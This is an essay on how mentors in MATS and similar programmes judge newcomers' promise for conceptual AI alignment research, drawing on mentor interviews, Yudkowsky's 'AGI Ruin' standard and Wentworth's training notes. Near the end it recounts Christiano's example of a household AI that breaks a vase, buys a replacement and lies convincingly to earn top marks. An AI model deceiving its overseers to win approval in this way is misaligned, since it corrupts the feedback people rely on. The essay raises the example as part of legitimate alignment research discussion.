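# Early signs of aptitude for conceptual AI alignment research

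## Conceptual alignment research and the problem of judging newcomers

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, measure its behaviour, change something and measure again. Conceptual alignment research is a smaller part of the field that relies mainly on argument, definition and mathematics, with few experiments to check its conclusions. Newcomers often enter it through short mentored programmes, where mentors have only weeks to judge who is likely to do good theoretical work.

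Mentors judge newcomers by what they can observe early: whether a newcomer asks their own questions, finds counterexamples, notices their own confusion, changes their mind under criticism, or makes progress on a small worked case. How much mentors can learn from this behaviour depends on the nature of the research and on how the programmes run.

### A question that proof alone does not settle

MATS, a fellowship that trains new alignment researchers in Berkeley and London, has a theory track in which one group works on the question "When should one boundedly rational learning-theoretic process come to trust another?" A boundedly rational reasoner has limited time and computing power. A learning-theoretic process is a reasoner described mathematically as something that revises its predictions when data arrive. A person overseeing an AI system is in the position of the first reasoner, deciding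 whether to trust the second. The person cannot redo all of the AI's thinking, or there would be no point in asking it, so they need some other grounds for accepting its conclusions.

Suppose a person has checked an AI's answers to a thousand questions, found them all correct, and now wants to rely on it for questions that nobody can check. That track record may be poor evidence about the new questions. So a researcher might look for a condition under which trust carries over from one kind of question to the other, write it down as a definition, and prove a theorem about any two learners that satisfy it. Other mathematicians can check the proof line by line, but it doesn't show whether the definition captures what people mean by trust, or whether any real AI system meets the condition.

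Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call that leftover part a conceptual question. People have no realistic access to the true answer to such a question and no accepted method for finding it, but they can make progress by considering and debating arguments. This definition excludes mathematical questions and many empirical ones. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. In voting theory, their example, people can prove whether a set of rules for elections contradicts itself, but not whether a formula faithfully represents the intuitive idea of fairness. The trust question is mixed in the same way.

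Usage varies a little. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by Carlsmith, defines "conceptual alignment research" as work that researchers cannot evaluate through experiments or formal methods. This would exclude proving a theorem about trust but include choosing the definition. The broader sense, which includes the mathematics, fits how people do the work, since the same person usually chooses the definition and proves the theorem.

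The boundary with experimental science is not sharp either. A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong objected that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Choosing between such numbers takes thought about what each laboratory measured. The objection seems right, so conceptual alignment research differs from experimental science in degree. Researchers can measure reabsorption again with a better method, but nobody can yet run the measurement that would settle when to trust a reasoner more capable than any that exists.

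### Why correction comes slowly

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes research tasks as lying on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on, whereas fuzzy tasks lack such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the answers. The paper is about handing alignment research to AI agents, but this distinction applies to human researchers' tasks too.

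Researchers who try to make AI more capable get quick feedback. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training, and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know whether a powerful system would act against its developers' intentions once deployed, but they cannot safely deploy one to find out. Instead, they run honesty tests or experiments on weaker models and judge what the results imply for the powerful system. Conceptual work is even further from direct testing, because its claims often concern systems that nobody has built.

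Scientific judgment without such a loop has a poor record. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, though they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after both Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues say that physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test, and that fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, correct themselves less well. They conclude that at any given moment most alignment research could be right or most of it could be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which.

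Newcomers do get one kind of quick correction, from arguing with other people. Cooper and colleagues hold that on philosophical matters, people find it easier to evaluate an argument than a conclusion, especially when they can see the claims it answers. For example, philosophers who cannot settle whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare has almost no force against somebody who defended utilitarianism only for finite cases. To record judgments of this kind, the team collected 951 critiques of short texts and rated each one for how central its target was, how strong it was against that target, and several other qualities.

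Cooper and colleagues print a text that claims to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts, using the premise that all of a certain aunt's beliefs are true. Three raters gave a mistaken critique of this argument overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and gave a sound critique 0.95, 1 and 1. This is weak evidence, because the two critiques were hand-picked, the raters had worked together on the project, and Cooper and colleagues grant that some subjectivity remains. Still, the example makes it plausible that a mentor can correctly tell a newcomer within a single meeting that an argument fails, even when neither of them can say whether the project will succeed. But the correction depends on the mentor's judgment, and if the mentor is mistaken about the larger question, the newcomer will probably adopt the mistake.

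### Ten weeks, and an hour or two in each

MATS's latest cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026. According to the cohort's page, *Autumn 2026*, fellows (the newcomers MATS accepts) work full time on a research project, write a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. They can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. When MATS opened applications for the next cohort, it announced a longer programme of twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027.

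In the theory track, mentoring hours vary by stream, which consists of one mentor, or a few with a shared agenda, and their fellows. The mentor who works on the trust question meets each fellow alone for an hour a week and holds a weekly two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. One theory mentor spends about two days a week with fellows in person, which is far more than usual. A mentor who spends one to three hours a week with a fellow will have spent ten to thirty hours with them by the end of a ten-week programme, and perhaps five to fifteen by the time the research plan is due.

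Fellows who have shown strong research potential may apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS decides quickly, since the extension begins about two weeks after the main programme ends. In recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of applicants, though the share of a whole cohort that continues may be lower because that figure leaves out fellows who never applied. Mentors' opinions also reach employers. Of the 123 respondents to a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 21 credited a reference from their mentor as one of the ways the programme had helped them.

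Some mentors decide sooner. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), put about 32 candidates for summer 2026 through a five-week online phase and then chose a subset for the full programme, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on the mathematics mailing list DMANET. His candidates can run experiments on today's models, so five weeks can produce results for him to judge. After the same five weeks, a theory mentor would have mostly conversation and notes to judge.

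MATS has grown quickly, from 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors in winter 2026 to an announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, its largest cohort to date. The selection data show slightly fewer fellows. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, and its *Stream–applicant matching* records 108 acceptances. Theory makes up a small share of the programme, though how small depends on what is counted. Winter 2027 has streams but no fellows yet, so its row in the table counts the streams listed in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*.

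| Cohort | What the count covers | Theory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026 | Symposium posters in the "Agency" category, the nearest to theory | 6 of 54 | 11% |
| Summer 2026 | Offers to people who had ticked Theory, alone or with other tracks | 36 of 126 | 29% |
| Winter 2027 | Streams under Theory | 6 of 56 | 11% |

The summer figure is an upper bound, since many of those 36 people may have joined other kinds of streams. The other two counts suggest about one place in nine, or 12 fellows in a cohort of 108. Even that may overstate conceptual research's share, because four of the six theory streams for winter 2027 are also listed under the Empirical track, and only ARC and Richard Ngo's stream are listed under Theory alone. A theory mentor therefore learns to judge newcomers from a few cases over several years.

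### Signals of promise and three tests

A signal of promise is a behaviour that a mentor treats, rightly or wrongly, as evidence that a newcomer will later do good research. A folk heuristic is a rule of thumb about such signals that mentors pass to one another, though nobody has checked its link to later work. For example, a mentor might say that the fellows who argue in their first meeting turn out best. This could well be true, even though it is unchecked.

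One test of whether a signal deserves weight is whether it is visible within weeks. In ten to thirty hours of meetings, a fellow may not get a chance to show it. For example, a fellow can change their mind under criticism only if somebody criticises a view they actually hold, and when the mentor proposes the project, that may not happen until late in the programme.

Another test is whether different observers judge the signal alike. If two people read the same notes and one sees deep curiosity where the other sees a lack of focus, the rating reflects the rater as much as the fellow. At MATS, research managers could serve as second observers, since they meet most fellows every week and help them plan and get projects unstuck. Observers can still agree and be wrong, as the physicists who believed in the aether were.

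The hardest test is whether newcomers who show the signal go on to do better research than those who do not. A signal can do well on the other two tests and fail this one. When tomatoes are grown on a windowsill, the tallest seedlings are visible within two weeks, and anyone with a ruler will agree on which they are. But the tallest have often stretched for lack of light, and they tend to grow into weak plants. MATS (2026) found something similar in its own selection data, where scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

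### Why mentors seldom learn whether they were right

Good theoretical work may take years to recognise, so mentors rarely get to compare an early judgment with its outcome. In a retrospective on its summer 2023 cohort, MATS wrote that the impact of a fellow's research and career is hard to evaluate until three to twelve months after the programme. That estimate covered all kinds of projects, and theory is slower. MATS expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends, and in August 2026 it launched a residency of six to 24 months, reasoning that foundational problems often need years of sustained work.

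The alumni survey shows that decisions about newcomers often come well before results. All 15 respondents from cohort 8.0, one of the most recent it reached, reported an affiliation with an AI safety organisation, but only 40% reported a publication since the programme. In the older cohort 6.1, 83% of 12 respondents had published. These are small groups of volunteers from all tracks, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey also measures jobs, funding and papers, which are poor indicators of whether theoretical work was any good. A paper on trust between learners can get its author a post long before anybody knows whether its definition was the right one.

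Besides taking time to check, a mentor's judgment can affect the outcome it predicts. An extension gives a fellow a stipend, more months with a mentor and a line on their CV, any of which might improve their later work. If that fellow succeeds, the mentor's confidence may have contributed to the success. A fellow whom the mentor judged unpromising may leave the field, and then nobody sees the theory they would have written.

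A real check would require mentors to write down their predictions at the end of a programme, and other researchers to assess the fellows' work several years later without knowing those predictions. The assessment would also have to include fellows who did not get an extension. With about a dozen theory fellows in a cohort, it would take many cohorts to distinguish a useful signal from luck.

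## What mentors say they look for

Without a check of that kind, the main evidence about which newcomers are promising is what mentors say. Some mentors were looking back at fellows they had worked with, some were choosing among applicants, and some were advising anyone who wanted to enter the field. These situations affect what mentors say, because a mentor reading applications has not yet seen how the applicants behave after a month without progress.

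### Seven mentors on their best fellows

*Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* (Akash, 2023) summarises interviews with seven current and former MATS mentors, whose experience came mostly from the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts. Akash, then a MATS contractor, asked which fellows had been most promising and what made them stand out, which important qualities most fellows lacked, and what the mentors wished their own fellows had had.

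The mentors' answers fell into five groups. One was endurance. Many fellows became discouraged when they did not quickly find a research direction, or when the first one or two came to nothing, but the most promising stayed curious and energetic without a clear direction. Another was resourcefulness. When promising fellows got stuck, they read around the problem, emailed people, and asked other fellows or nearby researchers for help. Many others lost time trying to work everything out alone.

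Mentors also wanted strong and concrete models of AI safety, roughly a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it. Some thought newcomers developed these by talking with people who already had good models, others by thinking about the problem alone for a long time. The other qualities they looked for were skill with machine learning, which mattered most to mentors who studied language models, and the ability to explain briefly what one had done and where one was stuck, which made short meetings more productive.

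Akash was surprised by how often social skills, mental health and motivation came up. Akash, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology, wondered whether the interviews were steering mentors toward these subjects, but mentors often put them among the top three things they listed, even in reply to very open questions.

None of the five groups covers finding counterexamples, noticing confusion, changing one's mind under criticism or working through a toy case. Asking one's own questions comes closest to being covered, because some mentors wanted newcomers to think alone for a long time. But this is weak evidence that the other four behaviours don't matter. Akash did not name the mentors, so readers cannot tell how many of them did theory. Asking what most fellows lack also misses qualities that nearly all of them have.

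The mentors judged which fellows were promising before they could know how the fellows' research would turn out. Some of the traits that impressed them also made fellows easier to mentor. Akash reports that fellows who found help elsewhere saved their mentors time, which a busy mentor will appreciate whether or not the fellow has an aptitude for theory.

### Whether mentors avoid saying "smarter"

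The newcomers Akash talked to often worried that they were not smart enough, were not geniuses, or had no PhD, but mentors seldom mentioned such things. A reader on LessWrong suggested this was because mentors find it uncomfortable to say that the better fellows were the smarter ones, even if it is true. Akash agreed that this might play a part, but had listened for polite substitutes, such as praise for someone's reasoning, judgment or research taste, and had rarely heard any. The closest was the wish for strong models of AI safety. Another reader replied that every group of qualities except endurance is strongly correlated with being smarter, so mentors might be describing aspects of intelligence in more polite terms.

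The interviewer's usual wording may also matter. In a separate post, Akash listed four questions to ask nearly everyone in the field, including what qualities people look for in promising researchers "beyond general intelligence". People answering that question will leave out intelligence. The questions Akash reported from the MATS interviews do not include that phrase, so it may not have influenced those answers.

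A commenter who had supervised machine-learning researchers for about eight years took the mentors' answers at face value. This supervisor would nearly always hire someone at the 90th percentile on two or three of the five groups over someone no better than the 70th who had a world-class result in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The comparison assumed that every candidate could earn above-average grades in a science or engineering degree at a good university. That assumption would explain why the mentors didn't mention intelligence, since all their candidates would already have enough of it.

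But the same commenter made an exception for some formal and theoretical areas of alignment, which very likely need to recruit mostly for something like "genius". The strongest defence of the mentors' list therefore doesn't cover part of conceptual alignment research. The list is quite possibly right for most of MATS but wrong for its theory track.

Even if raw intelligence matters most in theory, a mentor has to judge it from what a newcomer does. The qualities on the list can at least be observed that way, though they may change over time. Akash thought all of them were at least somewhat trainable. One commenter estimated that a year earlier they had been about two standard deviations less relentless and one standard deviation less resourceful. This is one person's guess about themselves, but if such changes are common, a fellow who gives up easily in October may no longer do so a year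 later.

### Depth, breadth and taste

MATS selects and develops fellows on three dimensions, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Depth is a thorough understanding of a specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the organisations and agendas in AI safety, a large stock of useful theorems and knowledge, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is good judgment about research direction, including choosing questions and hypotheses, deciding which assumptions to test, and knowing when to drop a line of work or change course.

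Taste, as MATS defines it, overlaps with several of the five behaviours. Choosing questions is close to asking one's own, testing assumptions can mean looking for counterexamples, and dropping a failing project is one way of changing one's mind. But taste is harder to see in an application than depth or breadth. A degree or an exam gives some evidence of depth, and a conversation can reveal breadth, but people show taste through their research choices, and many applicants have made few.

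MATS staff told prospective applicants that the ideal candidate had knowledge equivalent to an introductory alignment course, postgraduate-level experience of technical research, and a wish to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Individual mentors then set their own questions and tasks. MATS admitted 63 of 429 applicants that winter, and mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Because mentors' time was the scarcest resource, MATS would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one, which favours people whose strength is easy to see.

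### The turn towards execution

In interviews with 31 people across the field in early 2024, MATS found that employers mostly wanted "iterators", researchers who run experiments quickly and learn from each result. "Connectors", who develop new theoretical ideas and link them to experiments, were in much less demand. Small organisations usually form around one connector's ideas and have little use for a second. MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and the preference for iterators was still strong.

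More and more mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can execute research, and not about what the fellow knows of AI safety strategy, according to Ryan Kidd of MATS. Kidd wrote this in a late 2025 LessWrong discussion with a critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the site. The critic argued that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected both claims and said that mentors' ratings of fellows' technical ability had consistently risen. But when the critic guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill, Kidd agreed that this was basically correct.

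Kidd thought this was good, and added that many respected mentors believe newcomers can learn strategy and taste on the job. Fellows' own scores weakly support this belief. Rocket and colleagues report that the average fellow in winter 2023–24 claimed a gain of 1.35 points out of 10 in taste over the programme, compared with 1.53 in technical depth and 1.93 in breadth. But people may find it harder to judge whether their taste has improved than whether they have learned a new subject.

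Another MATS mentor in the discussion said that theory is at a disadvantage because, even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that outsiders easily recognise as an achievement. For a recent cohort, this mentor had selected people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce such a project. A mentor who valued execution above all might well have rejected them. Because so many mentors are experimental, statements about what "mentors" want mostly describe what experimental mentors want.

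### Why theorists are hard to recognise

In *MATS Models*, written during the summer 2022 programme, John Wentworth described an attempt to train researchers in teams made up of a theorist, an experimentalist, and a writer who helped the others clarify their ideas and wrote up the results. He thought experimentalists were the easiest to recruit, because a CV full of machine-learning experience is usually a decent guide. The writer's skills were fairly easy to test, because good writing with examples is good evidence of them. Theory skills were the hardest to recognise, especially when the would-be theorist was bad at explaining things, as he said most were.

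The reason is probably that theory begins as a vague intuition. Wentworth, crediting the idea to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the hard step as making that intuition precise enough to support a proof. One example in *MATS Models* starts with someone planning a party for ten people. All ten invitations must give the same time and place, or the party will fail. The general idea is that a planner's actions must be consistent with one another to steer the world into one unlikely state. The theorist then has to define "consistent" formally. Halfway through, the theorist may only be able to say that the actions need to "point in the same direction". A mentor who hears only this can't easily tell whether there is a theorem behind it.

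Wentworth advises the person helping to ask repeatedly for concrete examples and to avoid suggesting solutions or objections, since a half-formed idea is easily replaced by somebody else's. This makes early judgment awkward for mentors, because the criticism that would test a newcomer's idea might also destroy it before the newcomer can state it.

Alex Altair, who leads a small group doing mathematical research on agents, came to a similar view in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). He concluded that writing skill is largely independent of research skill. The evidence for this is thin. The fellowship had four fellows, and Altair says it had produced no results worth publishing, so there was little research to compare with the writing. A MATS mentor quoted by Rocket and colleagues gives some support, describing one or two fellows as hidden talents held back by poor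 communication.

Richard Ngo's criterion seems to conflict with Wentworth's view. MATS's *Richard Ngo*, which describes a stream on how agents form coalitions and change their values, gives "clarity of reasoning" as the main basis for choosing fellows. The stream mainly suits people with strong mathematical backgrounds who have read some of Ngo's work on the topic and find it interesting. Someone can reason clearly but explain their argument badly, and a mentor who reads an application or talks to an applicant has to infer the reasoning from the explanation. So if Wentworth is right, the criterion will miss some good theorists. Ngo could reasonably accept this because the work is abstract and exploratory, with no experiment to expose a muddled argument.

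### Choosing people for theory, and advising them

Dovetail, Altair's group, has described its selection in unusual detail. For the first fellowship, Altair received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, who joined one person from an earlier project. He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics or were plainly not interested in the subject, and others because their research interests were too far from his own or they were too advanced for him to help. The last two reasons concern fit with a particular mentor, so an applicant rejected for them might still be very promising.

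For its latest fellowship, Dovetail (2026) asked for people ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics. It called this quality "mathematical maturity" and required no other specific knowledge. Applicants had a 20-minute conversation and then an hour-long interview in which they and the group came up with possible projects. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a proposal. The proposal lets applicants show some independence, though by then the group has helped shape the ideas.

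The fellowship lasts ten weeks, and Dovetail estimates that people need about six of those weeks to learn enough to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. Altair's earlier estimate for getting people up to speed was three months. Either way, the group has to choose fellows before they can do the research, so it makes sense that it looks for things an interviewer can see straight away, such as mathematical skill and enthusiasm.

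*My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021) advises people to think about aptitudes they could build in many different jobs, including conceptual and empirical research. Replying to a reader, Karnofsky said that conventional success is an important early sign of fit for many of these aptitudes. Wentworth says something similar about experimentalists but offers no comparable credential for theorists.

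*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt on LessWrong), comes closest to the five behaviours. Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to defer to others as little as possible on questions that steer their research, and to doubt their own ideas until they understand the fundamental reason those ideas cannot work. Newcomers are advised to spend five or ten times as long as they otherwise would on proposing complete designs for safe AI and then breaking them. Benson-Tilsen argues that people who cannot doubt their ideas in this way will not contribute significantly to the hard parts of the problem.

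This is much stronger than anything the seven mentors said, and tsvibt presents it as one person's view, written quickly and without evidence. At the time, tsvibt had worked on the problem for about a decade and had mentored a number of people "with unknown success". The essay also describes what newcomers will need to do, rather than what mentors should expect a good newcomer to do in the first month. Someone might be bad at breaking proposals at first and good at it after a year of practice.

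In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, a commenter, probably Benson-Tilsen, turned similar ideas into a standard for judging people. The discussion was about reviving Refine, a short programme that had tried to help newcomers find new approaches to alignment. Another participant thought it harsh to judge such a programme only by whether it produced truly new directions, since few people would manage that even if everything went well. The commenter proposed a lower bar, that established alignment researchers judge participants to be well on the way to developing promising new directions. The signs would be relentless resourcefulness (including about how one does research), an ability to generate ideas and discard bad ones, and a willingness to tackle the hard parts.

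Resourcefulness appears both in the 2023 interviews, which covered several kinds of mentors, and in a standard written for conceptual work. But the 2024 proposal uses established researchers as judges, so it depends on their ability to recognise a promising direction.

### Who names the five behaviours

The table compares these statements with the five behaviours. "Partly" means the mentor names something similar. For example, Wentworth's exercises include listing how alignment strategies fail and inventing concrete examples for abstract claims. Wentworth trained these skills, but *MATS Models* does not present them as ways to pick out good theorists.

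| Who | Kind of research | Own questions | Counter-examples | Own confusion | Changing one's mind | Toy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mentors interviewed by Akash, 2022 cohorts | Mixed | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Wentworth, 2022 | Theory, paired with experiment | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Rocket and colleagues, winter 2023–24 | All MATS tracks | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
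| Altair, 2025, and Dovetail, 2026 | Mathematics of agents | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Mentors as Kidd describes them, 2025 | Mostly experimental | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ngo, on the MATS stream page | Philosophy and mathematics of agents | No | No | No | No | No |
| tsvibt, undated | Theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Mentors mention asking one's own questions most often, though they usually describe only part of that behaviour. Only tsvibt mentions noticing confusion, telling newcomers to ask themselves what their fundamental confusions are. None mentions responding well to criticism from a mentor. MATS looks for people who know when to abandon a line of work, and tsvibt wants people to doubt their own ideas, but a fellow could do either alone and still argue stubbornly in meetings. The omission is odd, since mentors are well placed to see how fellows take criticism. They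 may take a good response for granted, or notice only bad ones.

There is some disagreement about toy cases. Wentworth made newcomers practise with concrete examples, but tsvibt imagines a researcher who spends a long time on a chess-playing AI before realising that it is too simple to reveal much about minds. tsvibt concludes that anything insufficiently like a mind will have the same limitation. On that view, quick progress on a toy case might even show that a newcomer has picked the wrong problem.

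Mentors also often mention perseverance, resourcefulness, clear communication, mathematical ability, and interest in the mentor's own subject, none of which is among the five. Perseverance and resourcefulness are the strongest alternatives to the five, partly because nearly everyone who attempts a theory project gets stuck, so a mentor is likely to see them. Other observers can see them too. Suppose a fellow spends three weeks defining when one learner should trust another, and the mentor shows that two hopelessly bad learners satisfy the definition. If the fellow returns the next week with two possible repairs and some advice from a probability theorist, even a research manager who can't follow the mathematics will notice.

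But the research manager would be just as impressed if neither repair could work. A persistent theorist can spend months improving a bad definition because there is no experiment to show that it is bad. Perseverance is probably necessary for conceptual work, but its value depends on whether the fellow can also judge which ideas to give up.

Mathematical ability is easier to assess early, because applicants usually have years of coursework and examiners mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. Ngo and Dovetail both ask for it, Altair turned people away for lacking it, and MATS counts it as part of depth. But much of the work at Dovetail starts with ideas nobody has yet put into mathematical form, and an applicant can have an excellent record in mathematics without ever having had to choose a definition.

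## Asking one's own questions

A newcomer asks their own question when they raise one that nobody gave them and can explain how the answer would change what people should believe or work on. Researchers may already have discussed the question for years, as long as the newcomer came up with it independently. A mentor can usually tell whether they did by asking how they arrived at it.

Suppose a mentor asks a fellow to work out when one learner should trust another, and a week later the fellow asks what the trust is for. A person might trust an AI to pick out documents that need a closer look but not trust its conclusions about them, and these two kinds of trust might need different definitions. If so, the fellow has discovered by asking that the mentor was treating two problems as one.

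Mentors can mistake several other behaviours for asking one's own questions. A fellow who suggests adding another learner to check the AI's work is proposing a solution, perhaps a good one, without changing the mentor's question. A fellow who picks the trust problem from six on the mentor's web page shows interest in it, and perhaps judgment, but the mentor asked the question. According to the education site edCircuit, Jacob Getzels, a psychologist who studied creativity, called ready-made problems "presented" problems. A fellow who wonders whether trust resembles magnetism is probably the only person in the cohort to do so, but the question is merely unusual unless they can say what would follow if it did.

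### Writing the list without being asked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set the highest bar for this signal in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects powerful AI to kill everyone. He wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it doesn't make someone a core alignment researcher, which takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He believed that finding and fixing the list's mistakes would take the same ability. Nobody else had published anything like it during the roughly five years he was busy with other things, so he concluded that probably nobody else could.

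Yudkowsky's underlying argument is sensible. He expects some of the worst problems to appear only when an AI is already dangerous, too late for anyone to learn from experiments. Somebody therefore has to foresee them, and a researcher who recognises a difficulty only after hearing a persuasive argument for it will miss those nobody has argued for yet. He also distrusted the usual credentials, because people who have done brilliant work in fields with quick feedback may not be able to do it without that feedback.

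The standard quickly proved hard to apply to particular people, though. In the top-rated comment, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger matched nearly all of the first 36 points on Yudkowsky's list to earlier writing by Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant, setting aside those that only answered a particular bad plan. Hubinger then defended three randomly chosen matches in detail. One reader more or less accepted two of them but rejected the third, which concerned training an AI to imitate human writing. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI good enough at this would need to contain something able to figure people out, whereas the earlier text dealt with whether the method could compete with others. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was finding new items for the list, and remembered even the best earlier work as a response to prompting.

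Christiano, who founded ARC, replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considered the list mostly rhetoric or teaching, and thought its choice of important ideas reflected Yudkowsky's own interests. ARC had already published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what people expect to hear. Christiano counted at least ten difficulties in that report that were as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and about half of the ten appeared in both. For example, an AI that learns to predict human judgments will also learn people's mistakes and repeat them in new situations. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky had overlooked people who already met his standard.

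Yudkowsky did not start from nothing either. He wrote that he had worked everything out with the "null string" as input, but when a reader questioned this, he named five people, including Vernor Vinge and Eric Drexler, who had arguably told him the subject was important. A newcomer who has taken an introductory course has had much more prompting, but the difference is one of degree.

Mentors also cannot use the standard to judge newcomers today, because the list is public and most newcomers will have met its arguments before they apply. A fair version would need a subject on which nobody has published the answers. Yudkowsky tried something like this in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). Roughly, a corrigible AI doesn't resist when people correct it or switch it off. He was about to publish, in a work of fiction, a list of principles for building such an AI, and he gave readers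 about a day to write a better one. He said beforehand that he didn't really believe in such tests, because he would fail many that other people had built around what they found easy.

One reader offered 15 principles after about 40 minutes' work, such as keeping the AI unsure of its task so that it asks people for guidance. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, called this the best list so far. Somebody else later spent about three hours expanding one of the replies into a post, *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* (2023). People could produce respectable lists quickly, but the challenge gave them the question, and nobody has checked whether those who wrote better lists went on to do better research.

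Christiano declined to write a list because he expected any verdict on the entries to come down to taste. He wrote instead about what separates corrigible behaviour from the rest. An AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house could tell the owner, clear up the pieces and keep quiet, or make a feeble attempt to hide the damage. The owner would like each of these less than the one before. But if the AI bought an identical vase and lied convincingly, the owner would notice nothing and give it top marks. The behaviours that earn high marks fall into two groups, honest and thoroughly deceptive, with poorly rated behaviour in between. Christiano thought that people trying to build corrigible systems should try to understand the difference between these two groups.

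His comment would have scored zero if the challenge were judged by the number of principles listed. But he had replaced Yudkowsky's question with his own and explained why it mattered, and one reader said the comment gave them a better intuition for corrigibility than anything they had read before. A mentor who sets newcomers an exercise should expect that the best response will occasionally come from someone who declines to do it as set.

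MIRI's 2025 revised edition of *AGI Ruin* has a shorter final section that leaves out the standard about writing the list unprompted. The cut was part of a general abridgement, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky changed his mind. The edition keeps his complaint that the field cannot tell real progress from noise. But if that is true, nobody can check whether people who meet his standard make more progress than people who don't.

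### Why first ideas look alike

John Wentworth, also writing in 2022, was answering people who wanted to fund nearly everyone who wished to try alignment research. They argued, as venture capitalists do, that funders should place many bets because a few successes will outweigh all the failures and funders are bad at spotting the successes in advance. Wentworth replied that this works only if the bets are uncorrelated, and that newcomers' bets are correlated because most newcomers, left to themselves, start with the same few bad ideas.

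He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some form of training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret another AI's internals or look for flaws in its plans. People who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until no more appear. People drawn to theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Entries to the ELK contest also clustered around similar ideas.

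Wentworth also estimated, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He thought they move faster if they look for holes in their own plans, argue with people who see the problem differently, or have already worked on related problems, and more slowly if they bury themselves in the details of one approach. He had noticed that philosophers were unusually quick. He wanted funders to pay specifically for getting newcomers through this stage, instead of hoping it would happen as a side effect of research. He had trained about a dozen people at MATS that summer and guessed that the programme had saved the median participant about three years.

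That last figure is especially unreliable. Wentworth reached it by comparing participants' project ideas with those he would expect from someone three years further along, after he had spent several days teaching the participants to predict his objections. That training probably made their ideas look better to him, whether or not they were better. He did try to keep his views separate from theirs, and he reported that participants sometimes said they had predicted his objection, which he took as a sign that they still disagreed with it.

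If the 75% figure is anywhere near right, mentors should give little weight to a newcomer's first idea. If promising and unpromising newcomers are equally likely to begin with AI that helps align AI, hearing that idea from an applicant shouldn't change a mentor's opinion of them. It is mostly a sign that the applicant comes from machine learning. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI work together but only the person knows the goal, so a mentor who rejected people for having common first ideas would have rejected him too.

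Later questions are better evidence, since by then the newcomer has had time to change direction. When a reader asked about lessons for a planned house for AI safety researchers in Berlin, Wentworth suggested tracking how often residents switched projects, problems or ideas. He warned that the measure would stop working once people tried to score well on it. It also counts switches that newcomers make only because someone senior has called their idea bad.

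### A bad idea or a whole research topic

Hubinger disagreed that the common ideas were bad, replying that they were reasonable directions but that each was an entire research topic and not yet an idea for solving alignment. Another reader said they had made the same mistake and had learned at a conference that their research ideas were really topics.

Mentors can listen for whether a newcomer finds a question within a topic. For example, "Train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" is a topic, and a newcomer who asks how anyone would know whether the AI had reported the serious flaws and not just the easy ones has found a question within it. That question can be their own even if three-quarters of their peers started from the same topic.

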